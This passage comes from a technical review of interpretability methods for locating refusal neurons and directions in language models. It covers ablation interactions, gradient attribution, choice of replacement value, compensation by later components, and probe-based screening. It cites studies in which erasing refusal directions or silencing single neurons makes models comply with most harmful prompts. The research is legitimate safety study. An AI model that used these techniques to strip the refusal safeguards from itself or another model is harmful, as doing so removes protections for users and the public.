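A search that keeps each apparently useless component ablated while it tests the next does slightly better than a single pass. In the OR case, ablating A changes nothing, so the search leaves A ablated, and refusal collapses when it ablates B as well. The search then reports B and discards A, but would have done the reverse had it started with B. Chen and colleagues found this dependence on order in a common search method of this kind. A test of sufficiency would not reveal the omission, because one neuron from an OR pair is enough to reproduce the behaviour. Chen and colleagues concede that the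 fuller circuits found by their own method did not reproduce the model's output noticeably better than the old ones, but removing the fuller circuits from the model did more damage.

### How large the interactions are

The gap between removing and restoring can be written as one number. Let $R_{11}$ be the score with both neurons intact, $R_{01}$ the score with A ablated, $R_{10}$ with B ablated, and $R_{00}$ with both ablated. Removing A has the effect $R_{11}-R_{01}$, restoring it has the effect $R_{10}-R_{00}$, and the difference between them is the interaction:

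$$I = R_{11} - R_{01} - R_{10} + R_{00}$$

It is −0.85 in the OR case, +0.85 in the AND case and zero in the additive case.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) derives the same equation for a component of a real transformer, with B replaced by everything that bypasses the component. The effect of removing a component equals the effect of restoring it plus the interaction. A single-pass score gives only this sum, so it can't show how much of the effect is interaction.

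The comparison of the two rankings covered every attention head in several models and used pairs of prompts, with the second prompt supplying the replacement activations. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the rank correlation was 0.92 when the second prompt swapped the names and 0.51 when it contained three unrelated names. It fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. On a task where the model fills in the year a war ended, which must be later than the year it began, the correlation in GPT-2 XL was 0.10. The size of the interaction depends on the model and on how far the experiment's replacement moves the activations.

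In GPT-2 small, the name mover with the largest restoration effect, 2.58 logits, had a removal effect of only 0.29 because the interaction was −2.28. It ranked first by restoration but twelfth by removal. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers ranked between 4 and 12 by restoration but between 15 and 128 by removal. Restoration underrated nine earlier heads that help detect the repeated name. All nine ranked in the top 26 by removal but between 19 and 139 by restoration, because their signal has no effect until the later heads that use it are also working. A restoration ranking could miss a refusal neuron in the middle layers for the same reason.

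Knowing that a component interacts with the rest of the model is not enough to tell which component can replace which. Three of those four backups had almost the same effect whether or not Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers. They found only through joint ablation that the effect of a different backup head grew from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name movers were gone, and that another went from hurting the task by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

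Ablating more components is not always a stronger test, either. Removing the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the margin for the correct name by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit contributed 1.44 while the circuit was working, but pushed towards the wrong name by 1.08 after it was removed. Refusal could likewise recover slightly as more neurons are ablated, and this would not mean that the added neurons were irrelevant.

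In general, the joint effect of a set is the sum of the single effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more components. Twenty candidate neurons have 1,048,555 such subsets, too many to test with real prompts. One compromise is to sample them. *Beyond Head Importance* (2026), a study of video models with 384 attention heads, ablated a random quarter of the heads 3,000 times and scored each head by the average loss in the trials that ablated it. In the OR case, this method would ablate B in about a quarter of the trials that ablate A, so A would score about 0.21 instead of zero. With a million neurons, though, one pair's effect could be hard to distinguish from the effects of the other neurons ablated in the same trial.

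### Why gradients can fail in the same way

Even one ablation per neuron can be too expensive. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test, counting each neuron separately at every token. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It multiplies the change an ablation would make to each activation by the gradient, the slope of the output measure $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to that activation in the intact run:

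$$\hat{I}(n) = (n_{\text{replacement}} - n_{\text{intact}})\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}$$

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts.

In a toy model from Chen and colleagues, two heads form an OR pair. Each outputs 1 when active, and a later step computes $m(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ from their sum $x$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The result is 1 if either head is active and 0 if neither is. When both are active, $x$ is 2 and the function is flat, so the gradient for each head is zero. Ablating either head alone also leaves the result at 1, so both methods miss both heads. With both heads off, at $x = 0$, the slope is 1 and the gradient estimate detects both.

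Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two ways the estimate can also miss effects that a real single ablation would detect. One is saturation. When a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, small changes in its inputs barely shift that attention, even if replacing an input entirely would redirect it. To correct for this, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the computation after them.

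The other is cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.10. If the indirect part is overestimated by a tenth, at −0.99, the estimated total is only 0.01 and the neuron drops far down the ranking. GradDrop, their remedy, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer. It then adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by one less than the number of layers, because blocking the neuron's own layer gives zero. In an 11-layer model, the estimate for this neuron would be 1.00 with the opposing layer blocked, zero with its own layer blocked and 0.01 with any of the other nine blocked. The average is then 1.09 / 10, or about 0.11, which moves the neuron back up the ranking.

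In Pythia-12B, GradDrop recovered the neurons that attribution patching had most underestimated on a single pair of prompts. Its benefit shrank when the researchers averaged over many prompts, since effects that cancel on one prompt often do not cancel on another. They recommend plain attribution patching when neurons are tested on a whole set of prompts, as they are in most refusal studies.

GradDrop can also help with some self-repair. If a later layer offsets a neuron's contribution, blocking that layer exposes the contribution. But it doesn't help with the toy OR pair, whose gradient is zero whichever layer is blocked. It also can't reliably find a backup that is dormant in the intact model, because no score taken from the intact model can identify such backups in general. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that they judge their estimates against single ablation, which already gives less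 weight to components whose loss the model repairs.

The same limit applies to their check for missed neurons. They ablate random sets of the remaining neurons, compare the sets that contain a given neuron with those that do not, and calculate an upper bound on any effect they may have missed. For neuron A in the OR case, the comparison gives 0.85 times the probability of ablating each neuron, or 0.0085 at a probability of 1%. They regard such a departure from the single effect as bias, but it is the useful part of the measurement for finding backups, and a small sampling probability nearly eliminates it. A low bound therefore does little to rule out neurons that matter only in combination.

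Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, try to estimate joint effects directly. They start from an OR gate inside the attention mechanism. Suppose a head gives half its attention to each of two tokens that carry the same information. Lowering the score of one token moves its weight to the other, and the head's output stays the same. The gradient for the attention score $a_j$ of token $j$ is

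$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

where $z$ is the output logit, $s_k$ is the share of attention on token $k$, and $g_k$ is the slope of the output with respect to that share. If the tokens that receive attention are interchangeable, their slopes are equal and the sum is zero. Edin and colleagues compare this to a firing squad in which two soldiers each fire a fatal shot. Preventing either shot alone does not save the prisoner, so each soldier looks innocent.

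Their method changes the backward pass in three places:

- It spreads the attention more evenly, so that tokens carrying different information enter the sum and the terms no longer cancel.
- It holds the normalisation divisor fixed, which removes the repair by rescaling that Rushing and Nanda described.
- It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two signals computed from the same input. With an input of 3 and weights of 4 and 5, the product is (3 × 4) × (3 × 5) = 180, but the ordinary gradient estimates the effect of removing the input at 360, because it counts the input once through each factor.

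The third change also applies to the gate and up branches of an MLP, where it corrects the double counting of the AND case.

On a public benchmark for locating circuits, the method averaged 2.13 on one measure, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier method tested on every task. The two methods were about equal on a second measure. In a related test, Edin and colleagues removed the method's three changes one at a time. Removing the attention change usually affected scores least and sometimes improved them, so most of the gain in that test seems to come from the other two. The attention change also covers only redundancy within a head. Two MLP neurons in different layers that can each sustain refusal would still be an OR pair, and the method has no specific way to handle them.

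Components that have little effect when ablated alone can also have large gradients. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained small four-layer transformers to sort numbers and compared the size of each component's weight gradients with the effect of ablating it. Some components had large gradients but lowered accuracy by only 3.1 percentage points on average when ablated one at a time, while ablating them together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye reports this as 14 times the damage that individual results predict, but divides by the average effect of one component instead of the sum of the effects. Each trained model has an average of 3.5 attention heads in this class, which would put the sum near 11 points and the true ratio nearer four.

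Ye concludes that gradients overvalue these components. The joint result suggests that single ablation undervalued them, so the gradient may have been more accurate in this case. The redundancy also varied between ten models that differed only in their random starting point. In one, ablating a single component caused an average loss of 9 points, and ablating the components jointly caused a loss of 14. In another, the average single loss was slightly negative and the joint loss was 73. If models trained on a simple sorting task differ this much, a finding about backups in one chat model may not hold for another trained in the same way.

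### How redundant is refusal?

None of these experiments measured refusal, and there is less direct evidence about it. A replication of Arditi and colleagues' work, posted in July 2026, erased refusal directions from the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in three ways: one direction taken from the most influential layer and erased at every layer, a separate direction for each layer, and separate directions at every layer except the most influential one. The model complied with 97, 97 and 98 of 100 harmful prompts, respectively, as measured by phrase matching. The write-up concludes that many layers carry refusal redundantly and that no single layer is necessary.

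The third condition shows only that one of the 32 erasures was unnecessary. Whatever the exempted layer writes stays in the residual stream, and the next layer's erasure can remove it if the two directions are similar, so the result doesn't establish that refusal would survive the loss of that layer alone. Comparing erasure at one layer with erasure at several would test that more directly. The study did erase at single layers to choose the most influential one, and some of those erasures were enough to turn refusals into compliance. The layers are therefore unlikely to be completely interchangeable, though partial redundancy between them remains plausible. Even partial redundancy would not show which neurons compensate for each other.

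*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identified a small set of attention heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Ablating these heads significantly raised refusal rates, so the refusal signal was evidently still available in the models. Such opposition between components can hide a refusal neuron just as well as redundancy can. If the suppressing heads respond to the refusal signal, ablating a refusal neuron also weakens the suppression, and the measured effect understates what the neuron contributes. The study concentrated on attention heads and left MLP blocks and interactions between layers largely unexplored, so it does not show whether refusal neurons compensate for one another.

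Two results are evidence against redundancy. Liu and colleagues found nearly additive effects in Qwen3-4B among neurons whose individual effects they could measure. Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) report in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* that silencing any one of certain neurons can stop refusal across diverse harmful requests in seven models. Such neurons would resemble the AND case. Each would be necessary, with no effective backup on the requests tested, and a single pass would find them all but overstate their combined share.

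These findings are compatible if refusal depends on a chain of steps. A few neurons early in the chain might each be indispensable, while several later neurons pass on the resulting signal and can compensate for one another's removal. A single pass would find the early neurons and miss most of the later ones. The evidence so far is consistent with this arrangement but does not establish it, because the studies used different models and acted on different units (directions, heads and neurons). If ablating one neuron stops refusal, that shows one step has no adequate substitute, but not how much redundancy the other steps have.

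## Choosing the value that replaces a neuron's activation

How much a neuron seems to matter depends partly on the value the researcher substitutes. Wei et al. and Zhao et al. set weights to zero, while Li et al. replace a neuron's activation with its average on harmless requests. These methods test different counterfactuals, so a neuron can seem important under one but not the other.

### Four common replacements

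Replacing an activation with zero tests whether the model would still refuse if the neuron contributed nothing. This needs no reference data, but zero may be an unusual value for the neuron. Suppose a neuron's activation stays near 5 on almost all text and rises to 6 on harmful requests. Setting it to zero removes the roughly constant 5 that later layers normally receive, along with the increase of 1 that signals harm.

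*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives the usual reason for calling zero ablation "aggressive". All components share the residual stream, so zeroing an irrelevant one can give later components, including some that may matter for the task, inputs outside their normal range. When models were cut down to the parts needed for one task, those pruned with zero ablation had to keep more components to perform well. In a search for refusal neurons, the same problem would produce false positives by flagging neurons that carry no information about harm but whose absence disrupts the neurons that do. Rushing and Nanda also recommend avoiding zero ablation because it changed the length of the residual stream more than the alternatives they tried, although its effect was not extreme for every head.

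Replacing a neuron's activation with its mean over a dataset tests whether the model still refuses when the neuron has the same average value for every request. This keeps the constant part of the activation and removes the variation, but the result depends on the dataset. The neuron's mean lies about midway between its average values on harmful and harmless prompts if half the prompts are harmful, but is close to the harmless average if the dataset is ordinary text with few harmful requests.

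Li and colleagues use a safe-input mean, the neuron's average activation over a separate set of harmless queries. They describe this as simulating an input that had appeared safe, and they prefer it to zero because zero can cause artefacts unrelated to safety. The replacement removes the neuron's evidence of harm and also supplies the value that normally accompanies a harmless request, so either change could be responsible if refusal falls. Because only one neuron is replaced, the rest of the model still reflects the harmful request, and there may be no real input that produces this combination.

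Resampling replaces the neuron's activation with its value on another real input, called the donor, to test whether the model still refuses. Each replacement is a value the neuron actually takes, but the result varies with the donor, so researchers average over several donors.

### How far a replacement moves the model

Li and colleagues checked how much their replacement disturbed the residual stream. For each of their ten models, they patched 20 neurons one at a time on 50 queries and divided the length of the patched stream by its length in the intact model. The average ratio ranged from 0.9953 to 0.9989, and the largest single deviation was 5.17%, in Qwen3-VL-2B. For three models, they also compared the stream's direction before and after patching, and the lowest cosine similarity was 0.970, where 1 means an identical direction.

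These figures show that a single patch usually changes the stream very little. They are weaker evidence that the safe-input mean is better than zero, because the check did not test replacement with zero. One neuron contributes a small part of a long vector, so many replacement values might pass the check.

The check also covers only single-neuron patches. In later stages, Li and colleagues hold all the neurons they have confirmed at their safe means together, and the final sets contain 48 to 130 neurons. If 100 neurons each shortened the stream by 0.3% and the changes added up, the stream would be about 30% shorter. The changes may partly cancel or overlap, but we can't tell from the single-neuron ratios whether they do.

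Li and colleagues found that joint ablation changed perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts text, by at most 7.4% on ordinary instructions. This is some evidence that the models still work. But on ordinary instructions the neurons should already be near their safe means, so holding them there changes little. Joint ablation disturbs the model more on harmful requests, so a check of it would need to measure the stream on those.

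### A common scale for replacement values

The length of the stream does not show what a replacement does to the neuron's own signal. Ahmad and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call the dose. They use pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a true statement and a false version of it. Let $a$ be the neuron's activation on the prompt under test and $a'$ its activation on the partner prompt. For a replacement value $v$, the dose $\lambda$ is

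$$m = \frac{a+a'}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a' - a, \qquad \lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

Ahmad and colleagues tested this scale on true/false verdicts and on the indirect-object circuit, not on refusal. To see how it would work for refusal, suppose a refusal neuron's activation is 4 on a harmful request and 1 on a closely matched harmless one. Then $m$ is 2.5 and $\Delta$ is −3.

| Replacement | Value | Dose | Effect on the neuron's signal |
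|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean value) | 4 | +1 | unchanged |
| Midpoint | 2.5 | 0 | favours neither kind of request |
| Value on the harmless request | 1 | −1 | matches a harmless request |
| Zero | 0 | −1.67 | goes past the harmless value |

Setting this neuron to zero is a stronger intervention than making the request look harmless. For another neuron, zero could instead exaggerate the response to harm. If the activation were 1 on the harmful request and 4 on the harmless one, zero would give a dose of +1.67. A researcher might then see refusal rise and conclude that the neuron opposes refusal, when its usual signal supports it.

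The dose of a mean depends on the reference set. Ahmad and colleagues show that it averages $2q-1$ over pairs, where $q$ is the share of the reference set that belongs to the same class as the prompt under test. A balanced set gives an average dose of 0. When the prompts under test are harmful, a safe-only set gives −1, and a set with 1% harmful requests gives −0.98. Using the safe-input mean is therefore closer to swapping in a harmless signal than to removing the harmful one. This is reasonable for testing what a harmless signal would do, but the effects are not directly comparable with those of a balanced mean.

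The formula divides by the contrast $\Delta$, so doses can vary widely between prompts, and an average can hide this. Suppose the same neuron has an activation of 2.2 on another harmful request and 1.8 on its harmless partner. Replacing 2.2 with a safe mean of 1 gives a dose of −5, even though the activation changes less than in the first example. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 with mean ablation. They calculated the dose from mean ablation of two name mover heads in GPT-2 small. The median was close to 0 for both heads, but the dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 on 8% of prompt pairs for one head and 40% for the other.

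Resampling spreads the doses differently. In the invented example, a harmful donor might supply another 4, which leaves the signal intact at +1, while a harmless donor supplies a 1, which gives a dose of −1. With a balanced set of donors the average dose is 0, but almost no individual run is near it. If the donors come from general text, the average dose depends on the neuron's usual value on such text.

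A refusal study using this scale would need harmful and harmless requests with very similar wording. Otherwise, the contrast would include differences in topic and style, and a dose of 0 would remove those too. Li and colleagues took their harmful and harmless queries from different datasets, which is enough to compute a safe mean but does not provide matched pairs.

### The constant that does least damage

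Li and Janson (2024), who are not the Li and colleagues of the vision-language study, let the task choose the value. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, they replace a component's output with the constant $a^*$ that gives the model the lowest loss, meaning the smallest error on the task. They compare it with every method that replaces the output with a value carrying no information about the current input, including zero, mean and resample ablation. If $\Delta_{\text{loss}}$ is the increase in loss under one of these methods and $\Delta_{\text{opt}}$ the increase under optimal ablation, then

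$$\Delta_{\text{opt}} \le \Delta_{\text{loss}}$$

Li and Janson attribute the excess, $\Delta_{\text{loss}} - \Delta_{\text{opt}}$, entirely to what they call spoofing, in which the replacement misleads later components as well as depriving them of information. The missing information cannot account for the excess, because the optimal constant withholds the same information and does less damage.

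Comparing zero ablation with replacement by the optimal constant can show whether a large effect comes from a poor choice of replacement value. If zeroing a neuron greatly weakens refusal but the optimal constant does not, later components probably depended on receiving some normal value from the neuron rather than on the information it carried.

For refusal, the loss used in optimal ablation has to include harmless requests that the model should answer as well as harmful ones, so that no constant suits both kinds. If the loss counts only whether the model refuses harmful requests, the best constant could be the neuron's usual value on those requests, which is about 4 in the invented example, and the ablation would appear to do nothing. Optimal ablation also doesn't prevent self-repair. Because it chooses the value at which the rest of the model performs best, a neuron with a good backup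 could look even less important than under zero ablation. Searching for the best constant also adds computation, so a study with thousands of candidates might reserve it for the few neurons whose results depend on the replacement value.

### How later components respond to the dose

Ahmad and colleagues used the dose scale to study compensation in Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They asked each model whether short factual statements were true or false, and measured the margin between the logits of the right and wrong verdicts. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53–57% of the model's total effect on the verdict.

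They then examined other directions, which here means single neurons, single channels of attention heads, and patterns extracted from the weights. They chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" or "wrong". Of these, 81 come after the core and can respond to a change in it.

To measure a direction's contribution $E$ at a given dose, the researchers set the core to that dose and recorded the margin. They then gave the direction the activation it would have on the partner statement, and recorded how far the margin fell. A positive $E$ means the direction supports the correct verdict, and a negative $E$ means it opposes it. Between −1 and +1, the results were close to a straight line:

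$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The constant "own" is the direction's contribution when the core is at its midpoint and favours neither verdict, so it comes from information that reaches the direction by other routes. The slope $\gamma$ measures how the contribution changes with the core's signal. The researchers call a direction with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay. A relay passes on the core's signal, so its contribution falls when that signal is removed.

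One neuron in Mistral has an own value of about −0.39 and a slope of about −0.40. On the fitted line, its contribution is −0.79 in the intact model, −0.39 with the core at the midpoint, and almost exactly 0 with the core at its partner's value. With the core at the midpoint, the neuron still opposes the correct verdict, but less strongly than in the intact model. A researcher might wrongly conclude from the increase of 0.40 that the ablation had made the neuron support that verdict.

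Ahmad and colleagues report that 68 of the 81 directions follow the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. They count a direction if its slope differs reliably from zero after correcting for testing many directions at once, even if the points do not lie close to the line. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the cut-off.

To test the lines, the researchers fitted them at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then ran the models at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation in the new results (held-out $R^2$), depending on the model family. This accuracy required separate own values for true and false statements. With one shared value, the predictions for Mistral were worse than using each direction's average.

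Because the new doses lie between the old ones, the test shows that the response is smooth but not that it is exactly straight. A curve fitted through the same three points had about a sixth of the line's weighted squared error, although adding curvature barely changed the slopes. Past −1 the response levels off, so the law is of little use for predicting the effect of zero ablation when zero lies well outside the neuron's normal range.

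A second test used the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, which other researchers had already mapped. Ten of the circuit's heads come after the two name movers that Ahmad and colleagues used as the core. Seven of them followed the law, all with negative slopes, and five of those seven were backup name movers. The copy-suppression head had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Two other backups showed no measurable response. The remaining head, the second negative name mover, had a curved response because the core affected it largely through the copy-suppression head. Its response became nearly straight when the researchers moved the copy-suppression head along with the core.

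### Does ablation release opposition or switch on a backup?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that an ablation releases opposition that was already there, rather than switching on a backup, as is usually thought. A single ablation cannot distinguish these accounts, because a component's contribution rises in both. In the invented cases below, the component's contribution rises by 0.4 when the researcher moves the primary from its clean value to the midpoint.

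| Component | Contribution at +1 | At +½ | At 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases opposition | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Takes over gradually | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Switches on | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

The intermediate dose identifies a component that switches on, because that component's contribution stays flat and then jumps. Ahmad and colleagues saw smooth responses, which is good evidence against sudden switching in the directions they tested. They also found that slopes tend to be steeper when the core's output weights align more closely with the direction's input weights (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models). Researchers can calculate that alignment without running the model, so at least part of the connection exists before any ablation. But the alignment may not predict the slope in particular, since it correlates about equally well with a direction's contribution in the intact model.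 The same opposing directions also responded in the base models, so instruction tuning did not create them.

But the straight line has the same slope, −0.4, for the first two rows of the table, and Ahmad and colleagues would call both components counterweights, although only the first opposes the behaviour in the intact model. Even a component that supports the behaviour can have a negative slope. One direction in Mistral has an own value of 0.30 and a slope of −0.08, so it supports the correct verdict by 0.22 in the intact model and by 0.30 with the core at the midpoint. Gong and colleagues found a similar pattern in the backup name movers, which as a group already supported the correct name before the ablation and supported it more afterwards.

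The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the title *Every Ablation Is a Dose: Counterweights and the Semblance of Self-Repair*. Many components that compensate are already connected to the primary and respond in proportion to the loss of its signal. Before the ablation, some of them were opposing the behaviour, and others were contributing less than they could. In a refusal search, those that were contributing less are still backups worth finding, because they contribute more when the primary fails. Those that were opposing refusal are not refusal neurons, but they make the primary's measured effect too small. This difference affects how to interpret later rounds of a search.

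Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one main task, read the answer at one token, and chose directions with recognisable truth-related words in their weights. That choice would have excluded any backup without such words. They also say their results don't rule out a component that has almost no connection to the primary in the intact model and becomes active only under ablation (the third row of the table).

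The experiments also differ from ordinary ablation in that a dose of −1 swaps the core values of the true and false statements. Replacing the core value with zero or a fixed mean gives both statements the same value, which can erase the difference between them but not reverse it. When a counterweight in these experiments changes from opposing the verdict to supporting it, this may be partly because the swap reversed the signal it opposes. Researchers who use a fixed replacement to study refusal should therefore not expect the same change of sign.

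### Why the estimates of rescaling differ

Compensation could also come from the final normalisation step, which can amplify the rest of the stream after an ablation. Ahmad and colleagues checked this for one strongly responding neuron in each of three models. If rescaling by a factor $g$ were the only change, a contribution of $E^0$ in the intact model would become $gE^0$, a change of $(g-1)E^0$. For the neuron in Qwen, $E^0$ was −2.86 on true statements, and $g$ was 0.89 at the strongest dose. Rescaling alone would have raised this contribution by 0.31, but it rose by 6.94. Rescaling therefore explains about 4.5% of the rise, the highest share in the audit. At a dose of −1, the share was never above 0.6%. Rescaling also cannot turn a negative contribution into a positive one, because $g$ is always positive.

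Rushing and Nanda's estimate of around 30% is a share of a different quantity, the ablated head's direct effect. The interventions also affect the length of the stream differently. Suppose the stream has length 10, and the ablated component supplies 3 units in one direction, with everything else at right angles to it. Removing those 3 units shortens the stream to about 9.5, so normalisation amplifies what is left by about 5%. Replacing them with 3 units in the opposite direction keeps the length at 10, so normalisation scales the rest of the stream as it did before.

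Rushing and Nanda's replacements mostly removed a head's contribution, whereas Ahmad and colleagues swapped in an opposing signal. Ahmad and colleagues say their audit does not apply to deletion, and they recommend holding the normalisation divisor fixed in deletion experiments. A refusal study that uses zero ablation should do the same. With a safe-input mean, the change in length may be small for one neuron, but the researcher should measure it again when silencing many neurons at once.

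### Testing the dispute on refusal

No experiment has yet tested refusal neurons at different points on the dose scale. Ahmad and colleagues conjecture that refusal may partly recover after researchers ablate a refusal direction because the ablation releases standing counterweights. A researcher could test this by setting a confirmed refusal neuron to doses of +½ and 0 on matched harmful and harmless requests, and measuring how much each later candidate contributes to refusal at each dose. A candidate that opposes refusal in the intact model and opposes it less at each step would fit the conjecture. A candidate that stays near zero at +½ and supports refusal at 0 would be a backup that the ablation had switched on.

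## Finding and testing candidate neurons in one round

Once researchers have chosen a replacement value, they can test any neuron, but testing all of them would take too much compute. Ablating a million neurons one at a time on 250 harmful queries would take 250 million runs of the model. Li and colleagues therefore work in two stages. They first screen all the neurons by comparing each neuron's activations on queries the model refused with its activations on queries the model answered, which takes only one run per query. They then ablate the 500 neurons with the strongest scores, plus 300 control neurons, which takes about 200,000 runs.

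### Labelling by behaviour

The screening data for text start with 900 harmful queries from three public safety datasets and 900 ordinary instructions. The model responds to each one, and Li and colleagues label the response a refusal if it contains one of 17 stock phrases. If it contains none, GPT-4o checks whether it is a refusal worded differently. The researchers keep only the harmful queries that the model refused and the ordinary instructions that it answered.

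Queries are labelled by the model's behaviour because a classifier trained to separate harmful from harmless content might just learn to recognise words about weapons. Content labels would also count a harmful query that the model answered as an example of its safety mechanism working.

This filter solves only part of the problem. In the remaining data, every refused query is harmful and every answered query is harmless, so a neuron that responds to weapons can look the same as one that responds to the decision to refuse. If the model refuses 95% of harmful queries, the filter removes one harmful query in 20 and changes little else. The discarded queries are the ones that could separate the two kinds of neuron.

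Models seem to represent harmfulness and refusal separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) finds harmfulness mainly at the end of the instruction and refusal mainly at the formatting tokens that follow it. Li and colleagues read activations at the last input token, which should favour refusal. The discarded queries could be used to check this directly. A neuron involved in refusal should respond more to harmless queries that the model refuses than to harmful ones it answers, and a neuron that detects harmful topics should show the opposite pattern.

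Some labels may also be wrong. GPT-4o reviews only the responses without a stock refusal phrase, so a response that apologises and then gives harmful instructions still counts as a refusal. Having GPT-4o read a sample of the phrase-matched refusals would show how often this happens.

### Screening with a probe

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of activations. Li and colleagues fit one for each layer and component, using 80% of the labelled queries, and then score each neuron $n$ on the other 20%:

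$$\text{score}_n = \mathrm{sign}(w_n)\cdot|d_n|, \qquad d_n = \frac{\mu_{\text{refused}} - \mu_{\text{answered}}}{s}$$

Cohen's $d$ is the difference between the neuron's average activations on refused harmful queries and answered harmless ones, divided by $s$, the typical spread of its activations within each group. If the averages are 4 and 1 and the spread is 1.5, $d$ is 2. The probe's weight $w_n$ supplies only the sign. The researchers standardise the scores within each layer and keep neurons more than three standard deviations from the layer's average. This leaves 1,800 to 2,300 candidates per model.

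*Tripwire* raises a good objection to ranking neurons by the size of their probe weights, which is that many different sets of weights would fit the training data equally well. In Qwen2.5-7B, the gate branch of one layer has nearly 19,000 channels, while a probe trained on 80% of 1,800 queries has at most 1,440 examples to learn from.

A probe's accuracy also doesn't show that it has found the right neurons. Chen and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from Llama2-7B's activations whether its response would be harmful. On four datasets not used in training, the classifiers averaged 79.4% accuracy with 1,500 of their safety neurons and 78.8% with 1,500 random neurons from the same layers. Information about safety is so widespread that almost any large sample of neurons contains it.

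*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) tested whether neurons that carry information are also the ones a model uses. It studied grammatical features such as number and tense in multilingual models, and compared two probe-based rankings with a plain ranking by difference in average activation. The plain ranking was not the best for training probes, but changing its top neurons affected the model's predictions more than changing those of the probe-based rankings. This supports using $d$ for the size of the score, although $d$ also divides the difference by the spread and the paper's ranking did not.

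The sign of a probe weight is less reliable, because when many channels carry overlapping information, it can flip if the probe is trained on slightly different data. Refitting the probe on resampled queries would show which signs are stable. The sign matters because Li and colleagues later confirm a neuron only if ablating it lowers refusal and the direction of that effect agrees with the probe. If agreement means a positive weight, neurons with negative weights can be among the 500 candidates but can never be confirmed. Some of them may be real refusal neurons, since the effect of an up channel in a gated MLP depends on the signs of both its activation and its output weights, and a channel could therefore promote refusal by becoming strongly negative. Reporting how many candidates failed only the sign rule would show whether this matters.

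The number of candidates is a poor guide to how many neurons are involved in refusal. In a normal distribution, 0.27% of values lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, which would be 2,700 neurons out of a million, so the cut-off would produce a list of roughly this length for almost any behaviour. Standardising by layer also means that a neuron needs a higher score to qualify in some layers than in others. If the average score is zero in two layers, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in one and 0.8 in the other, a score of 1 qualifies in the first layer but a score of 2 does not qualify in the second.

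The screen can detect only neurons whose average activation at the last token differs between the two groups. For example, a hypothetical neuron might rise to 3 on a tenth of harmful queries, all about one topic, and otherwise vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Its $d$ would be only about 0.25, so it would probably fail the screen even if refusals on that topic depended on it. A neuron that detects a harmful word earlier in the prompt and passes the signal on through attention could also fail. Running the screen separately for each type of harm would help find topic-specific neurons, and reading activations at earlier tokens would help find neurons that respond before the last token.

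### Measuring the fall in refusal

For each of the top 500 candidate neurons, Li and colleagues replace the activation with its average on harmless queries and record how far the refusal score falls. They write the average fall over 250 harmful queries as $\overline{\Delta P}_n$. The score depends only on the first generated token, so each measurement takes a single run of the model.

In some models, the first token of a response is a good predictor of refusal. *SDialog* (2025) reports that Llama-3 8B Instruct gives the token "I" an average probability of 0.95 on harmful requests. On harmless requests, the most likely first token is "Here", which averages 0.26. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) checked a related score, the log-probability of the opening "I can't", against 11,000 labelled responses from Llama-3.2-3B. About 88% of the refusals began this way. On a balanced sample,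 the score had an AUROC of 0.764, meaning that a refused prompt scored higher than an answered one about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is much lower than the 94–100% agreement that Liu and colleagues found for their logit gap. However, Liu and colleagues tested only harmful prompts, most of which a well-trained model refuses, so a measure that always predicted refusal would also have done well.

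Many of the 17 phrases begin with "I", so the refusal score may largely be the probability of that one token. The score may stay the same when an ablation changes "I can't help" to "I can help", even though the refusal has ended. It also falls if the ablation changes "I can't" to "Unfortunately" and the model still refuses. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) instead adds up the probabilities of whole refusal phrases, each calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This score distinguishes "I can't" from "I can" but takes more computation. It still depends on a hand-made list, a drawback that *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) notes for first-token scores.

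Repeating the search with different refusal tokens is a useful check, because the choice of tokens can change which neurons it finds. When Liu and colleagues expanded their refusal tokens from one to three, 54% of their top 50 neurons stayed in the top 50. With an entirely different refusal token, only 30% did. A researcher can also ablate a few of the confirmed neurons and generate full responses to see whether a lower score corresponds to fewer refusals.

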